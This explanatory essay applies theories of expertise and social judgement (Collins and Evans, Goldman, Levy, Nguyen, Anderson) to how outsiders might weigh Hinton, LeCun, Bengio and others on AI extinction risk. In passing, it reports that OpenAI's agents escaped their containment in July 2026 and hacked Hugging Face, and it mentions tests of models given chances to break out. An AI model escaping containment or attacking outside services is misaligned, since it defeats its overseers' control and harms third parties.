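# How outsiders judge AI risk experts: general social cues and firsthand knowledge

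## The two kinds of outside judgement and what they are asked to do

Ubiquitous discrimination and local discrimination are two ways of judging an expert without understanding the expert's subject. Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists of science at Cardiff University, named both. Ubiquitous discrimination relies on the general social understanding that any competent member of a society has, such as the ability to notice evasion or a wariness of people who profit from what they recommend. Local discrimination improves this judgement with firsthand knowledge of the people or places being judged. Collins and Evans had nuclear plants and physics laboratories in mind. Artificial intelligence now puts a much larger public in the same position, because well-known scientists and company heads disagree openly about whether the technology could kill everyone, and hardly any of their listeners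 can check the reasoning.

### Two laureates and a listener

Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's nearest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, for deep learning, the neural-network method underlying today's AI. In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC programme Newsnight that a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity seemed not unreasonable, though nobody really knows how to estimate it. He used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away. 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, reports that he now thinks it may be ten years or less. Three weeks later LeCun told a reporter that he was not worried "at all". *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) describes him as the only one of the three laureates who is not deeply concerned.

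A Korean report, 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, lists the reasons LeCun gave in Seoul in October. He said that outside mathematics and software, current AI mostly reproduces knowledge people already have, and that developers can fine-tune language models (train them further) so that they do not give dangerous answers. He also said that progress comes gradually across many fields, so no system will suddenly appear with superhuman powers. Hinton's main reasons are that humanity has never dealt with anything that may soon be cleverer than itself, and that it would get no second chance if such a thing took over.

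A listener can understand all of those sentences without knowing whether the fine-tuning would hold, or whether gradual progress in many fields rules out a sudden jump in the one that matters. Credentials don't help the listener choose between the two men, who hold the same prize for the same body of work. The philosopher Alvin Goldman called this the novice/2-expert problem and listed the evidence a layperson might use to decide which expert to believe.

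That leaves outsiders to judge the speakers themselves, and the speakers encourage this. LeCun told Forlini that people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", and that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, is "deluded". Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that Hinton's predictions had all been wrong, and that a number does not become scientific because a scientist says it, according to DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋：AI灭绝人类的概率，是10%到20%* (October 2026). Listeners need no mathematics to understand such remarks, and are being asked to judge someone's motives, state of mind or record.

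### Expertise as something a group holds

Collins and Evans (2002) argue in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* that because politics moves faster than scientific agreement, somebody has to decide who counts as an expert while the experts are still arguing. Earlier sociologists had shown that people without certificates sometimes know things that officials have missed. This was a good reason to let more people into technical decisions, but it didn't establish where to stop, which Collins and Evans called the problem of extension. They responded by treating expertise as real, something that some people have and others lack whatever their certificates say.

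On this view, expertise is mostly tacit knowledge, which people gain through sustained contact with a group of practitioners and cannot get from reading alone. *Transmuted Expertise* (Collins and Weinel, 2011) gives the example of Joseph Weber, who pioneered the search for gravitational waves. By about 1975, most of his field had stopped believing his claims to have found them. In 1996 he published a paper that could have led to a Nobel Prize if physicists had accepted it. Collins, who had spent years among those physicists, asked a large sample of them about the paper and found that he was the only person who had read it. An outsider in a library would have seen a published paper by a founder of the field, and could not have learned from any journal that everyone in the field knew to ignore it.

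In *Rethinking Expertise*, published five years after the 2002 paper, Collins and Evans set out a "periodic table" of expertises built on tacit knowledge. Its specialist row starts with beer-mat knowledge, which lets someone recite how a bishop moves without being able to play chess, and continues through popular accounts to the field's own literature. The next two kinds can be acquired only by spending time with people in the field: interactional expertise, which is fluency in the field's talk, and contributory expertise, which is the ability to do its work. Collins himself is the standard case of interactional expertise. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans 2015) recounts how he found himself arguing technical physics with the physicists he was studying, though he was not one of them. Most people who follow the AI debate stop at popular accounts. The diligent ones read papers, but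 judging from the Weber story, that seems to help less than one might hope.

A separate row covers meta-expertise, which is skill at judging experts or their claims rather than skill in the experts' own field. Three of its five entries require some grasp of the subject. Technical connoisseurship comes from long familiarity with what experts produce, as when an architect who has never laid a tile can tell good tiling from bad. Anyone who uses a chatbot every day has a little of this about chatbots, which helps somewhat in judging claims about what they can do this year but very little in judging claims about extinction. Downward discrimination is the ability to spot people who know less than oneself. Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016), in *Expertise revisited II*, mention a protester who thought that genetically modified crops would be radioactive because their developers had used radioactive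 markers. Someone with a modest education can see the mistake. Referred expertise is experience from one technical field applied in another, as when a physicist runs a telescope project.

Ubiquitous and local discrimination require no understanding of the subject. Collins and Evans call both of them transmuted expertise, because the judge starts with a social question (whom should I believe?) and ends with a technical answer (the flask is safe, the vaccine works). *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises*, a set of reading notes on the 2007 table, adds that the technical forms of judgement work only on people with less expertise than the judge, while the social forms can be applied to anyone. A person who knows nothing about neural networks can therefore use them to judge a Turing laureate, though the judgement may be wrong.

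### The used-car question

The everyday version of ubiquitous discrimination is asking whether you would buy a used car from this man. Richard Nixon notoriously failed this test because of his dark stubble and tendency to sweat. Collins and Weinel are unimpressed by the test. They remark that Nixon may have been responsible for Watergate, but he looked the same when he went to China, which they count as one of the great things he did.

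Collins and Weinel's other example is a crash test held on 17 July 1984 at Old Dalby in Leicestershire. Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board drove a train into a flask of the kind that carried spent nuclear fuel around the country. Tso, Vince and Young (2007), in *Smash Hit! Magnox Lesson for Today*, put the train's speed at 100 miles an hour. The flask survived. In remarks quoted by Collins and Pinch (2009) in *Crash!*, the board's chairman, Sir Walter Marshall, said the public had been unwilling to take the experts' word and had wanted to see a demonstration. Now they had seen one, he said, and if this did not convince them, nothing would. The public remained unconvinced, which Collins and Weinel put down partly to his baggy blue-grey suit and "told you so" manner.

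The public was more or less right about Marshall's presentation, which did leave something out. Other experts noticed that the board had taken the wheels off the flask's wagon, and that there were no rails beyond the point of impact. Wheels could have dug into the ground and made the blow worse, and a rail could have pierced the flask. Television viewers had no way of seeing that either detail mattered, so they had not detected the omission, and their distrust was no evidence that the flasks were dangerous. As Collins and Weinel also point out, Marshall presumably wore the same suit when he was being completely honest, and people cannot judge honesty from a cue that is present either way.

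A second crash that year misled the public in the opposite direction. In December, American authorities flew a remotely controlled Boeing 720 into the ground in California to test a fuel additive meant to reduce fires. The plane burned, and newspapers and viewers concluded that the additive had failed. Experts disagreed because a steel pylon had entered one of the engines, the fire was much less severe than it looked, and some passengers could have escaped. People had believed what they saw rather than judging anyone's manner. Collins and Evans argue that the organisers of both crashes should never have invited the public to judge the technical result.

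Ubiquitous discrimination can draw on better evidence than a speaker's suit or sweating. The 2002 paper suggests asking whether the person making a claim belongs to the right social networks, has relevant experience, seems to have integrity, or is known for unreliable claims in the past. One can also ask whether the claim itself is consistent and whether it is worryingly self-serving. These questions are sensible, but some take more than a glance at a television screen to answer, and someone who has followed the person's claims over time can judge their past reliability much better.

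### Living beside the plant

In the example that Collins and Evans use most, the people who had been keeping watch lived near the nuclear reprocessing plant at Sellafield, formerly Windscale, in north-west England. Brian Wynne interviewed hill sheep farmers there after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, and his 1992 paper, *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, traces their distrust of official reassurance a long way back. In 1957 a reactor on the site caught fire and burned for days, sending a radioactive plume over much the same hills that Chernobyl's fallout later reached. Farmers poured away contaminated milk for weeks and made little fuss. The authorities kept much about the fire secret. In the 1980s an official inquiry confirmed an excess of childhood leukaemia in the area without settling on a cause. It later emerged that the plant's operators had misled the inquiry, inadvertently or not, about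 how much radioactivity they had released.

After the Chernobyl accident, scientists and politicians first dismissed the effects of the fallout as negligible. Six weeks later, on 20 June 1986, the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas, saying the ban would last only three weeks. After three weeks it made the ban indefinite, and about 150 Cumbrian farms were still under it years later. The forecasters had used a model of caesium in alkaline clay, which binds it. But upland soil is acid peat, in which caesium stays mobile and passes back into the grass and then into the lambs.

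Residents had therefore compared claims with outcomes repeatedly over decades, and they had relatives and neighbours working at the plant. Collins and Weinel think the residents' distrust of the plant's spokesmen was quite reasonable, and that people living farther away, with less concentrated experience, could not have had the same grounds for it.

People who retell this story tend to leave out two complications. One is that the farmers were also experts on sheep, in the full contributory sense. When scientists fenced animals into plots to try out a mineral that binds caesium, the farmers warned that hill sheep lose condition in pens, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them and later quietly gave up the experiment for that reason. The warning drew on technical knowledge rather than any kind of discrimination, so it should not count as evidence that social judgement is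 reliable.

The other complication is that at least some of the farmers were probably wrong about why the forecasts failed. Many told Wynne that the scientists were conspiring with a government that wanted to undermine hill farming. On Wynne's own account of the soils, the scientists had made an unwitting mistake and then failed to own up to it. Years of firsthand experience had shown the farmers that these sources were unreliable, so they had good reason to discount official forecasts. But that experience was a poorer guide to whether the cause was dishonesty or error, which matters a good deal for predicting how the same people will behave next time.

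### Does closer mean better?

Collins and Weinel rank these judgements by how close the judge is to the experts. Ubiquitous discrimination is the least reliable. They accept that it can do better than chance and has a few clear successes, such as the public's confidence that nobody faked the Moon landings, but they distrust most of its uses. Local discrimination is somewhat more reliable. Domain-specific discrimination should be the most reliable. It is the non-technical judgement that technical experts make of their own colleagues, such as who is careful or honest.

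Even experts need social judgement, because of a circle that Collins found in gravitational-wave physics. If one team sees an effect and another does not, the first can always reply that the second did the experiment badly. The only direct sign of a well-done experiment is that it gives the right result, and the right result is what they are arguing about. Physicists get out of the circle partly by asking who did the work. Collins and colleagues reproduce a list of what gravitational-wave physicists took into account. It includes honesty as known from an earlier working partnership, a history of failures and "inside information", but also the prestige of a scientist's university and the scientist's nationality. The list makes it plausible both that insiders know more about each other than anyone else does and that some of what they go by is prejudice.

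By 2016 Collins and his colleagues had sharpened the contrast. They judged ubiquitous discrimination too unreliable to count as a contribution to the technical side of a decision, but called local discrimination potentially far more powerful. Their best example is whistle-blowing, where a worker or neighbour discovers that people are not doing technical work honestly. The whistle-blower needs to understand the science only well enough to have a basic idea of what honest work requires.

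The ranking is plausible, but it rests on selected cases and an argument about access. None of these papers sampled judgements at each distance and counted how many were right. Wynne's work also gives a reason to expect exceptions. He found that what the farmers believed, and whom they trusted, depended on the social networks they identified with, several of which influenced them in different ways. Someone who moves closer to an expert gains information, but usually also gains loyalties, grudges or a salary that could bias their judgement.

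Domain-specific discrimination faces a further difficulty with AI, because it requires a relevant domain and nobody agrees which one that is. A review of the 2007 book in American Scientist (2008) complained that its categories do not show a juror or a voter which fields are relevant or which experts to trust, and that they work best when one specialty has unquestioned relevance. No specialty has that status in the extinction dispute. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a partisan work that uses the term "deniers", argues that skill at building AI is not skill in AI safety, much as a software developer is not necessarily a cybersecurity expert. If that is right, LeCun's colleagues in machine learning are not obviously the insiders whose opinion of him should count. But LeCun could raise the same objection to safety researchers' opinions of each other.

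Firsthand knowledge is also different from a track record. Collins and Evans list credentials, track record and experience separately from the meta-expertises, as criteria by which anyone might sort experts. A dated forecast is part of a track record, and a stranger can check it without knowing the forecaster. What a colleague saw in a meeting is firsthand knowledge for the colleague, but not for the people the colleague tells. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that executives and senior researchers who speak carefully to the press express fear in private. Coxon was in a position to know this, but readers of the post were not and had to decide whether to believe Coxon using the same general social sense they would apply to any other stranger.

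### Who is judged, and for what

Three groups do most of the talking. The laboratory leaders are executives of the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Amodei at Anthropic and Sam Altman at OpenAI. Safety researchers, who work inside or outside those companies, study how advanced AI could cause severe harm and how to prevent it. They include Coxon and Bengio, whom CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (November 2026) introduces as the most cited scientist alive. Hinton, who built neural networks and now warns about them, fits loosely in this group. The skeptics are public figures with relevant standing who think that catastrophic risk, or the AI progress it depends on, is overstated. LeCun is the best known of them. Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026) reports that Huang, another skeptic, dismissed as nonsense the idea that AI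 could wipe out humanity.

Some skeptics are involved in the AI industry. LeCun has founded a company, AMI Labs, and Huang's company sells the chips that the laboratories use. Company heads are also divided, since Amodei and Altman are among those giving the warnings.

A listener may want to know any of three things about these people, and can easily confuse them. Candour is whether a speaker says what they believe and leaves out nothing that matters. Marshall may have sincerely thought his flasks were safe and still lacked candour, because of the wheels. Near-term accuracy is how well a speaker's forecasts about AI match outcomes that are already known. Long-run judgement is whether the speaker is right about the chance and nature of an AI catastrophe, which no event has yet settled.

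In one interview, LeCun criticised both Amodei's long-run judgement and his candour. He called Amodei deluded, which attacks his judgement but accepts that he means what he says. He also said that Amodei tries to distance himself from a philanthropy linked to effective altruism, the movement known for its concern with AI risk, while being "totally into it", which is a charge against his candour. Both criticisms could be true, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Someone who concluded only that LeCun had discredited Amodei would have confused the two.

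When Hinton left Google in 2023, he said that only after leaving could he talk freely about the risks. This is some evidence of his candour, because he no longer had an employer to embarrass, but it has no bearing on whether 10% is too high. Coxon's post has the same limitation. If it is accurate, the people building these systems really are afraid, but their fear doesn't show that what they fear will happen.

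Huang's complaint that Hinton's predictions have all been wrong is a different kind of argument, which uses near-term accuracy to assess long-run judgement. This is reasonable, but it assumes that whatever made someone misjudge a technology's next few years would also make them misjudge its ultimate danger. Hinton answered that he had not been predicting anything. He wanted to convey that the danger was real, and compared it to a car with a 10% chance of rolling over, which nobody would get into. This is a fair reason for caution, but if the number is not a prediction, it cannot be scored for accuracy, and outsiders lose one of the few things they could have checked.

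Long-run judgement is the hardest of the three for any outsider, near or far, because people learn whom to trust by seeing whose claims hold up. The residents around Sellafield got good at discounting reassurances because events repeatedly tested them. Nobody has watched a series of predicted AI catastrophes happen or fail to happen and noted which sort of person was correct, so nobody knows how someone who is right about this looks or sounds. Lesser events do not easily show who is right, because experts can interpret the same event differently. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped the closed environment meant to contain them and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hinton said that people had regarded such things as pure fantasy a few years ago, and now they had happened. LeCun said that the agents had done exactly what they were asked to do, inside containers that people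 had designed badly.

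## Arguments over whether outsiders can pick the right expert

Philosophers disagree about whether a layperson choosing which expert to trust can do better than guess. John Hardwig held that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind, because the layperson lacks the expert's reasons and could not weigh them anyway. Goldman (2001) replied in *Experts* that a layperson who lacks those reasons may still have grounds for thinking one expert's reasons are better than a rival's.

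### What a listener can check

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a listener can use to decide which of two experts to trust: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, third parties' appraisals of their competence (including degrees and other credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records. Some of these are much harder for the listener to use than others.

Arguments are the hardest evidence for a novice to judge. Many of an expert's premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice has no way of knowing whether they are true. The novice will also struggle to judge how strongly they support the conclusion. But if one expert offers a rebuttal to every point and the other never does, Goldman thinks this is some evidence that the first has greater expertise, even for a novice who cannot judge the rebuttals. He is warier of treating speed and fluency as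 evidence, since a well-coached witness has both.

Outsiders can quickly look up experts' credentials, though Hinton's and LeCun's are equally good. They can also fairly easily discover interests that might bias an expert. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

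Track records may be the best source of evidence, but using them seems contradictory, because outsiders would need to know the right answers to score an expert's past ones. Goldman's solution is that a statement only experts can judge now (esoteric) may become one that anyone can check later (exoteric). Few people in 2001 could have worked out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing in Santa Fe that day will know. A speaker who is repeatedly right about such things must have some way of knowing them that outsiders lack.

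Forecasts about next year's AI models fit this pattern well, but the claim that AI may kill everyone does not. It would become exoteric only by coming true, when nobody could use the information. An uneventful year doesn't settle whether the claim is right, because someone who gives catastrophe a 10% chance also expects most years to be uneventful.

### When agreement adds weight

An outsider can count the experts on each side without technical skill, but needs it to interpret the count. Goldman's treatment relies on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose an expert would believe a claim 80% of the time if it were true and 40% of the time if it were false. The expert's belief then has a likelihood ratio of 2, so a listener who started at even odds should move to two to one, or about 67%.

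Now a second expert agrees. The ratio for both beliefs together is the first expert's ratio multiplied by this fraction:

P(second agrees, given that the first believes the claim and it is true) ÷ P(second agrees, given that the first believes the claim and it is false)

A disciple who believes whatever the first expert believes has a probability of 1 on both lines, so the fraction is 1 and the listener should not change their confidence in the claim. Someone who follows the first expert only 40% of the time also adds nothing if that rate is the same whether the claim is true or false. But if the second expert would agree 90% of the time when the claim is true and 45% of the time when the first expert is wrong, the fraction is 2, the combined ratio is 4, and the listener should raise their confidence to 80%.

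A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if the two experts are at least partly independent, meaning that the second had some chance of catching a mistake by the first. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. The second expert may have reached the belief by a separate route, such as a different experiment, or may have started from the first expert's argument, looked hard for objections the first had missed, and found that none of them worked.

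The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that listeners could assume experts had formed their views independently until they had a reason not to. Goldman thought this too generous, because people who work in the same field often learn from the same third person. Nguyen notes in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* that David Coady and Jennifer Lackey have both challenged Goldman's case against judging by how many experts agree.

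Hinton and Bengio both warn of catastrophe. To treat their warnings as separate evidence, a listener would need some reason to think that Bengio would not have been worried if Hinton's reasoning were bad. They come from the same small field and may well have been persuaded by the same arguments, so their views are probably independent only to the extent that each examined those arguments critically, which outsiders rarely see. The agreement of skeptics who took their view from LeCun should count for less for the same reason.

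### Four disputes in which social judgement could work

Collins and Weinel discuss a few cases in which ordinary social sense works or should have worked, including the belief that astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969. Physical scientists tend to explain their belief with technical details, such as the radio blackout when the capsule passed behind the Moon, or how high the astronauts bounced. *Transmuted Expertise* points out that NASA could have faked all of that. Knowing about space also did little to prevent doubt, since American astronauts seriously wondered whether the televised Soviet spacewalk of 1965 was fake.

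The stronger argument is social. A hoax on that scale would have required many people to keep quiet, and somebody would have talked. The Soviet Union had strong reasons to expose a fake but never said there was one. An outsider can follow this argument without knowing any physics, but only because the alternative to believing the experts was an impossible conspiracy.

By contrast, anyone who followed the news by the late 1990s could tell that scientists had tried and given up on cold fusion, the claim that nuclear fusion could take place in simple apparatus near room temperature. Martin Fleischmann, who co-founded the field, still believed in it, and he was a Fellow of the Royal Society with an enviable record. Citizens who relied on credentials or track record, two of Goldman's five sources, would have wrongly trusted him. They needed to notice that mainstream scientists had reached a consensus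 that a few determined dissenters could not change. Collins and Weinel remark that a scientist from another planet, with only the published papers to read, would have found this consensus harder to recognize than an ordinary newspaper reader did.

During the MMR scare, the public could have judged the experts well but largely didn't. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield, a British doctor, suggested at a news conference that the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella might cause autism. He had slight evidence of an association between autism and measles virus in the gut, and none specifically about the combined vaccine. Epidemiological studies found no link between the vaccine and autism. Collins and Weinel think parents would probably have seen this imbalance in the evidence if journalists had reported it, but journalists gave the two sides equal standing.

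Thabo Mbeki, South Africa's president, made a related mistake in October 1999, when he took a settled scientific controversy for an open one. Doctors elsewhere had used the drug AZT since 1994 to reduce the risk that pregnant women with HIV would infect their babies. Mbeki defended his government's refusal to provide it by citing a "huge volume of scientific literature" on its dangers. Some papers were critical of the drug, but Weinel searched the medical databases and found only one peer-reviewed paper from the 1990s arguing that the risks outweighed the benefits, against hundreds arguing the opposite. That paper relied on studies from the 1980s and early 1990s and appeared in a journal with a history of publishing fringe work. Reviews of the drug's safety published in 2000 left it out.

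This last case is weak evidence for relying on ordinary social sense, because exposing the error depended on a sociologist's trained understanding of how journals and citations work. Collins and Weinel therefore give that skill a separate name, sociological discrimination.

### Open and closed controversies

All of these cases except the Moon landings depend on whether a controversy is closed. A controversy is closed when specialists have stopped arguing about a claim and ignore the people who still press it, and open when they still think the disagreement needs an answer. Someone with no grasp of the subject can sometimes tell that a controversy is closed, because closure depends on how the specialists behave. Closure does not guarantee that the specialists are right. Collins and Weinel accept that the critics of AZT might yet have turned out to be right, but a government has to act on the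 best judgement available at the time.

The dispute over AI catastrophe is open. As far as a newspaper reader can tell, nobody in the field treats Hinton, Bengio or LeCun as Weber's colleagues treated Weber, so the test, applied correctly, does not favour either side. That result still gives a listener decent grounds to doubt anyone who says that experts have settled the question, and to be unimpressed when Huang calls the danger nonsense.

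Researchers could test Wakefield's claim about the MMR vaccine by comparing vaccinated children with unvaccinated ones, and they found no link to autism. Nobody has been able to run the equivalent comparison for superhuman AI, so the AI risk debate doesn't have studies on one side and nothing on the other, as the MMR dispute did. A skeptic might say that Hinton is in Wakefield's position because he has never observed the thing he warns about, but the lack of direct evidence counts much less against Hinton than it did against Wakefield.

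The Moon-landing argument is a little stronger, but only as evidence that the people warning about AI are sincere. It is hard to believe that they are all pretending in order to sell a powerful product, as some listeners suspect, when some of them, like Hinton and Coxon, have left the companies that sell it. But people can sincerely share a mistake without anyone organising it. The AI case also differs because the Soviet Union did not dispute the Moon landings, whereas opponents of the AI warnings readily tell reporters that the people giving them have an agenda.

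Some smaller questions in the dispute do get settled. Neither Hinton nor LeCun denies that OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026, so a listener can safely accept that it happened. What the escape shows about more capable systems is still disputed.

### Criteria for anyone with an internet connection

Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher writing about democratic politics in 2011, was more hopeful than Collins and Weinel. She proposed four criteria, set out in Bennett's *Judging Expert Trustworthiness* (2022), that she thought anyone with a high-school education and web access could apply. First, the listener checks the speaker's credentials in the relevant field. Second, the listener checks the speaker's honesty, looking for conflicts of interest and any habit of misrepresenting opponents. The third criterion is what Anderson calls epistemic responsibility, or answering to other inquirers. A speaker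 who keeps repeating a claim without responding to objections fails this test, even if the listener could not have judged a proper reply. Fourth, the listener checks whether the experts who meet these criteria agree with one another.

Johnny Brennan, another philosopher, objects that this is harder than it looks. A novice who doesn't already know the state of the field cannot easily tell whether a dissenter has answered the objections or only appeared to. The novice also cannot spot what philosophers call an epistemic trespasser, an expert who makes claims about a subject outside their expertise. Brennan's example is William Happer, a physicist who denies that humans are changing the climate. Many people would not realise that physics is the wrong credential, and climate science does employ physicists. Brennan adds that people who already hold the wrong opinion most need the criteria but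 are the least likely to apply them correctly.

Bennett partly defends Anderson, whose scheme already ranks specialists above eminent outsiders. He would remove the outsiders altogether. He also thinks the objection assumes that novices know nothing, when in practice they can do some reading and get better at telling a reply from an evasion. Brennan is not completely pessimistic, and suggests that novices should examine their own reliability as well as the experts'. In a later exchange in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, he accepted that two of his critics, Jamie Watson and Martin Hinton, were right to temper even that limited optimism.

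Melissa Lane's objection, which Bennett also reports, matters most for AI. She argues that credentials help when scientists face crackpots, but not when several disciplines claim the same question. AI is roughly in the second situation, as the dispute over whether its builders are also experts on its safety illustrates. LeCun, Hinton and Bengio all pass the credentials test if machine learning is the relevant field. All three give reasons, and Hinton's comparison with a car that may roll over at least has the form of a reply to Huang. Anderson's last criterion requires a consensus, which does not exist. Her criteria would rule out many confident amateurs but do little to help a listener decide which of the disagreeing experts to believe.

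### Whether the checklist itself takes expertise

Levy (2024) makes a more thorough objection in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*. He accepts that each of Goldman's criteria separates reliable experts from unreliable ones, but denies that novices can apply them well enough to tell which side deserves their trust. In a dispute that persists, he argues, applying any of the criteria eventually requires answering a question that only an expert could answer.

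Levy gives the example of independence among experts. Climate contrarians usually accept that most climate scientists disagree with them, but attribute the consensus to groupthink. To answer that charge, a listener would need to know how much scientists should rely on one another, which is often a great deal. Biologists take much of evolutionary theory on trust and drop lines of research because colleagues have dropped them. The right amount of deference varies between fields, and only someone in the field can know what it is.

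The other criteria have similar problems. A well-prepared industry advocate can out-argue a real expert who debates badly. Scientists without company money still depend on grants and care about prestige, so a novice cannot easily tell whose incentives are more distorting. Track records don't help if experts dispute them. Levy notes that researchers still disagree about whether the 2008 recession raised or lowered mortality, even though mortality is one of the easier things to measure.

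Levy compares the novice to the epistemic trespasser, an expert who relies on their own assessment to settle questions outside their field. Such experts are unreliable, and a novice who chooses between two climate scientists is doing the same thing with less training, so the novice should be at least as unreliable. On this view, people use the criteria to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts well-known universities trusts the people those universities employ, and someone who trusts different institutions does the same with theirs. Both are checking credentials, but more careful checking won't help if the original trust was misplaced. Levy would rather change the environment so that reliable sources reach more people and signs of trustworthiness are harder to fake, much as trade associations once helped strangers do business.

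One of Levy's reviewers suggested that outsiders could look for long chains of training and citation, which genuine experts have and dissenters lack. Levy agrees that this exposes cranks but doubts it exposes skilled imitators, who can recruit people with real credentials and blame gatekeeping for any gaps in their training or citations.

In Goldman's defense, he asked only whether a novice can justifiably give one expert more credence than another, which is a more modest task than settling the dispute. A listener whose confidence in one expert rises from 50% to 55% because the other has an obvious financial interest has hardly overstepped their competence. Levy could answer that a listener without expertise can't tell whether the favored expert has less visible interests that are just as distorting, so even the direction of the change is unsafe. That objection seems right in some cases but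 too strong as a general rule.

Levy also says that disputes don't last when a track record is easy to read, so people have already used any record that would help settle one. This argument fits climate change better than AI, where a forecast made two years ago may have come due last month and few listeners will have checked it.

The residents around Sellafield are a harder case for him, because their distrust came from their own experience rather than from a newspaper or a university. But they had judged only one source, and that judgement did not help them decide which rival scientist to believe instead.

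### Cognitive islands

Nguyen worries about what happens when the judge's own understanding is faulty. He calls a field a cognitive island if non-experts have no way to test who is good at it and it has no link to another field where they do. Car repair is not an island, because anyone can tell whether the car starts. Non-experts can't test particle physicists directly, but nuclear engineers rely on particle physics and anyone can tell whether a reactor works, so a working reactor gives outsiders a reason to trust the physicists. Nguyen thinks morality and the appreciation of art are probably islands.

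On an island, people have to use their own understanding of the subject to decide who else is good at it. Those who understand it well choose good advisers and improve, while those whose understanding is badly flawed choose advisers with matching flaws, whose agreement makes them more confident. They can't detect the error because they would need to use the same flawed understanding to notice it. Nguyen calls the result a runaway echo chamber, and stresses that it can trap people who are neither lazy nor dishonest.

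Predictions of AI catastrophe seem close to what Nguyen calls a cognitive island, a subject in which outsiders cannot identify the experts. AI itself is easier to judge, since anyone can see whether a chatbot writes working code, and its success is a good reason to trust the people who built it about how to build it. That success is only weak evidence for their views on extinction. Reactors would not have worked if particle physicists had been badly wrong, but chatbots will work exactly as before even if Hinton or LeCun is wrong about extinction. Safety researchers do make some claims that tests can check, such as how a model behaves when it has the chance to break out. The subject may therefore be better described as what Nguyen calls a cognitive swamp, where identifying the experts is hard for outsiders but not impossible.

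A listener who finds it obvious that machines cannot have goals will tend to think LeCun reasons more clearly than Hinton, while one who grew up on stories of rogue computers may think the opposite. Either listener could read widely for years and grow steadily more confident in that judgment.

Nguyen thinks expert advice can still be useful on islands, and argues at length against Michael Cholbi, who came close to denying this about morality. Hardly anyone is a complete novice. A person with partial understanding can notice that a friend keeps raising considerations that turn out, on reflection, to matter, and can reasonably infer that the friend understands more. This requires starting out more right than wrong. It also does not help with public disputes, because people with different starting points will recognise different experts, and no credential will satisfy all of them. Nguyen also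 considers a radical remedy, letting everyone influence one's beliefs instead of filtering sources. In the computer model he cites, this worked only on the assumption that confident people tend to be correct.

### Trusting people who admit ignorance

Socrates thought himself slightly wiser than a man who believed he knew things he did not know. Skipper (2020), in *The Humility Heuristic*, turns this into a rule for choosing advisers and derives it from probability theory. Let p be the claim at issue, T the event that the speaker asserts p, and H the event that the speaker admits to not knowing about some other matter, q. The rule is that

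P(p | T and H) > P(p | T)

In words, the claim is more likely to be true if the person who asserts it has also admitted ignorance about something else. Skipper proves that this holds whenever three conditions do:

- P(T | not-p and H) < P(T | not-p). People who admit ignorance about q are less likely to assert p when p is false.
- P(p | H) ≥ P(p). The admission is not itself evidence against p.
- P(T | H) ≥ P(T). The admission does not make it less likely that the speaker will assert p.

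The proof uses Bayes' theorem. The probability that p is false, given both the assertion and the admission, is P(T | not-p and H) × P(not-p | H) ÷ P(T | H). Under the conditions, the admission lowers the first term, does not raise the second and does not lower the divisor, so it lowers the probability that p is false.

The rule's usefulness depends on how often its conditions hold, and Skipper gives a counterexample to each. A friend who loves nineteenth-century technology may happily admit to not knowing the president of Switzerland and still bluff about who invented the light bulb, so the admission is little evidence that the bluff is true. If the friend would certainly have heard q had p been true, then not knowing q is evidence against p. And someone who names the capital of France but claims not to know the capital of Italy is behaving so oddly that a listener should wonder why. Skipper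 thinks such cases are unusual. He also claims only that humility raises the probability somewhat, without saying by how much. He uses this to answer the objection that a physicist's modesty about cosmology tells us little about the same physicist's views on child psychology, since the rule requires only a small increase.

The rule applies only when a speaker asserts a claim outright and shows humility about something else. Skipper excludes hedged claims, such as "I suspect so, but I might be wrong", because they are usually weaker evidence than a flat statement. This limits the rule's use for AI risk, where Hinton admits that nobody really knows how to estimate the risk he is estimating. He may deserve credit for candour, but not on the basis of Skipper's theorem. The first condition would also weaken if public figures learned that audiences reward modesty, since people who are careless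 with the truth could then admit to small gaps in their knowledge without losing anything. Experiments would have to test whether listeners do reward modesty.

### Believing a warning and following advice

Speakers on AI make recommendations as well as factual claims, and Bennett argues that following a recommendation takes a different kind of trust from believing a claim. In one of his cases, a woman with breast cancer believes everything her doctor tells her about the disease and the treatments. The doctor recommends surgery, radiation and chemotherapy. But she has recently divorced and gone back to work, the chemotherapy would mean months of discomfort, and she suspects the doctor has considered only how to minimise the medical risk. She can reasonably keep believing the doctor about the facts while declining to follow the advice.

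Bennett says that to follow a recommendation on trust, a listener needs good reason to think the expert has good reason to believe the advice serves the listener's values. The expert must understand those values but need not share them.

Suppose a laboratory head persuades three people that AI could kill everyone, and recommends a law under which only licensed companies may train the most capable models. One of them thinks the law would restrict the freedom to do research too much. Another wants the same safety but expects the work to move to countries that require no licence. The third runs a small company and suspects that the law was designed to suit large ones. All three can object to the law and still believe the warning. Bennett describes people who reacted to pandemic policy in much the same three ways.

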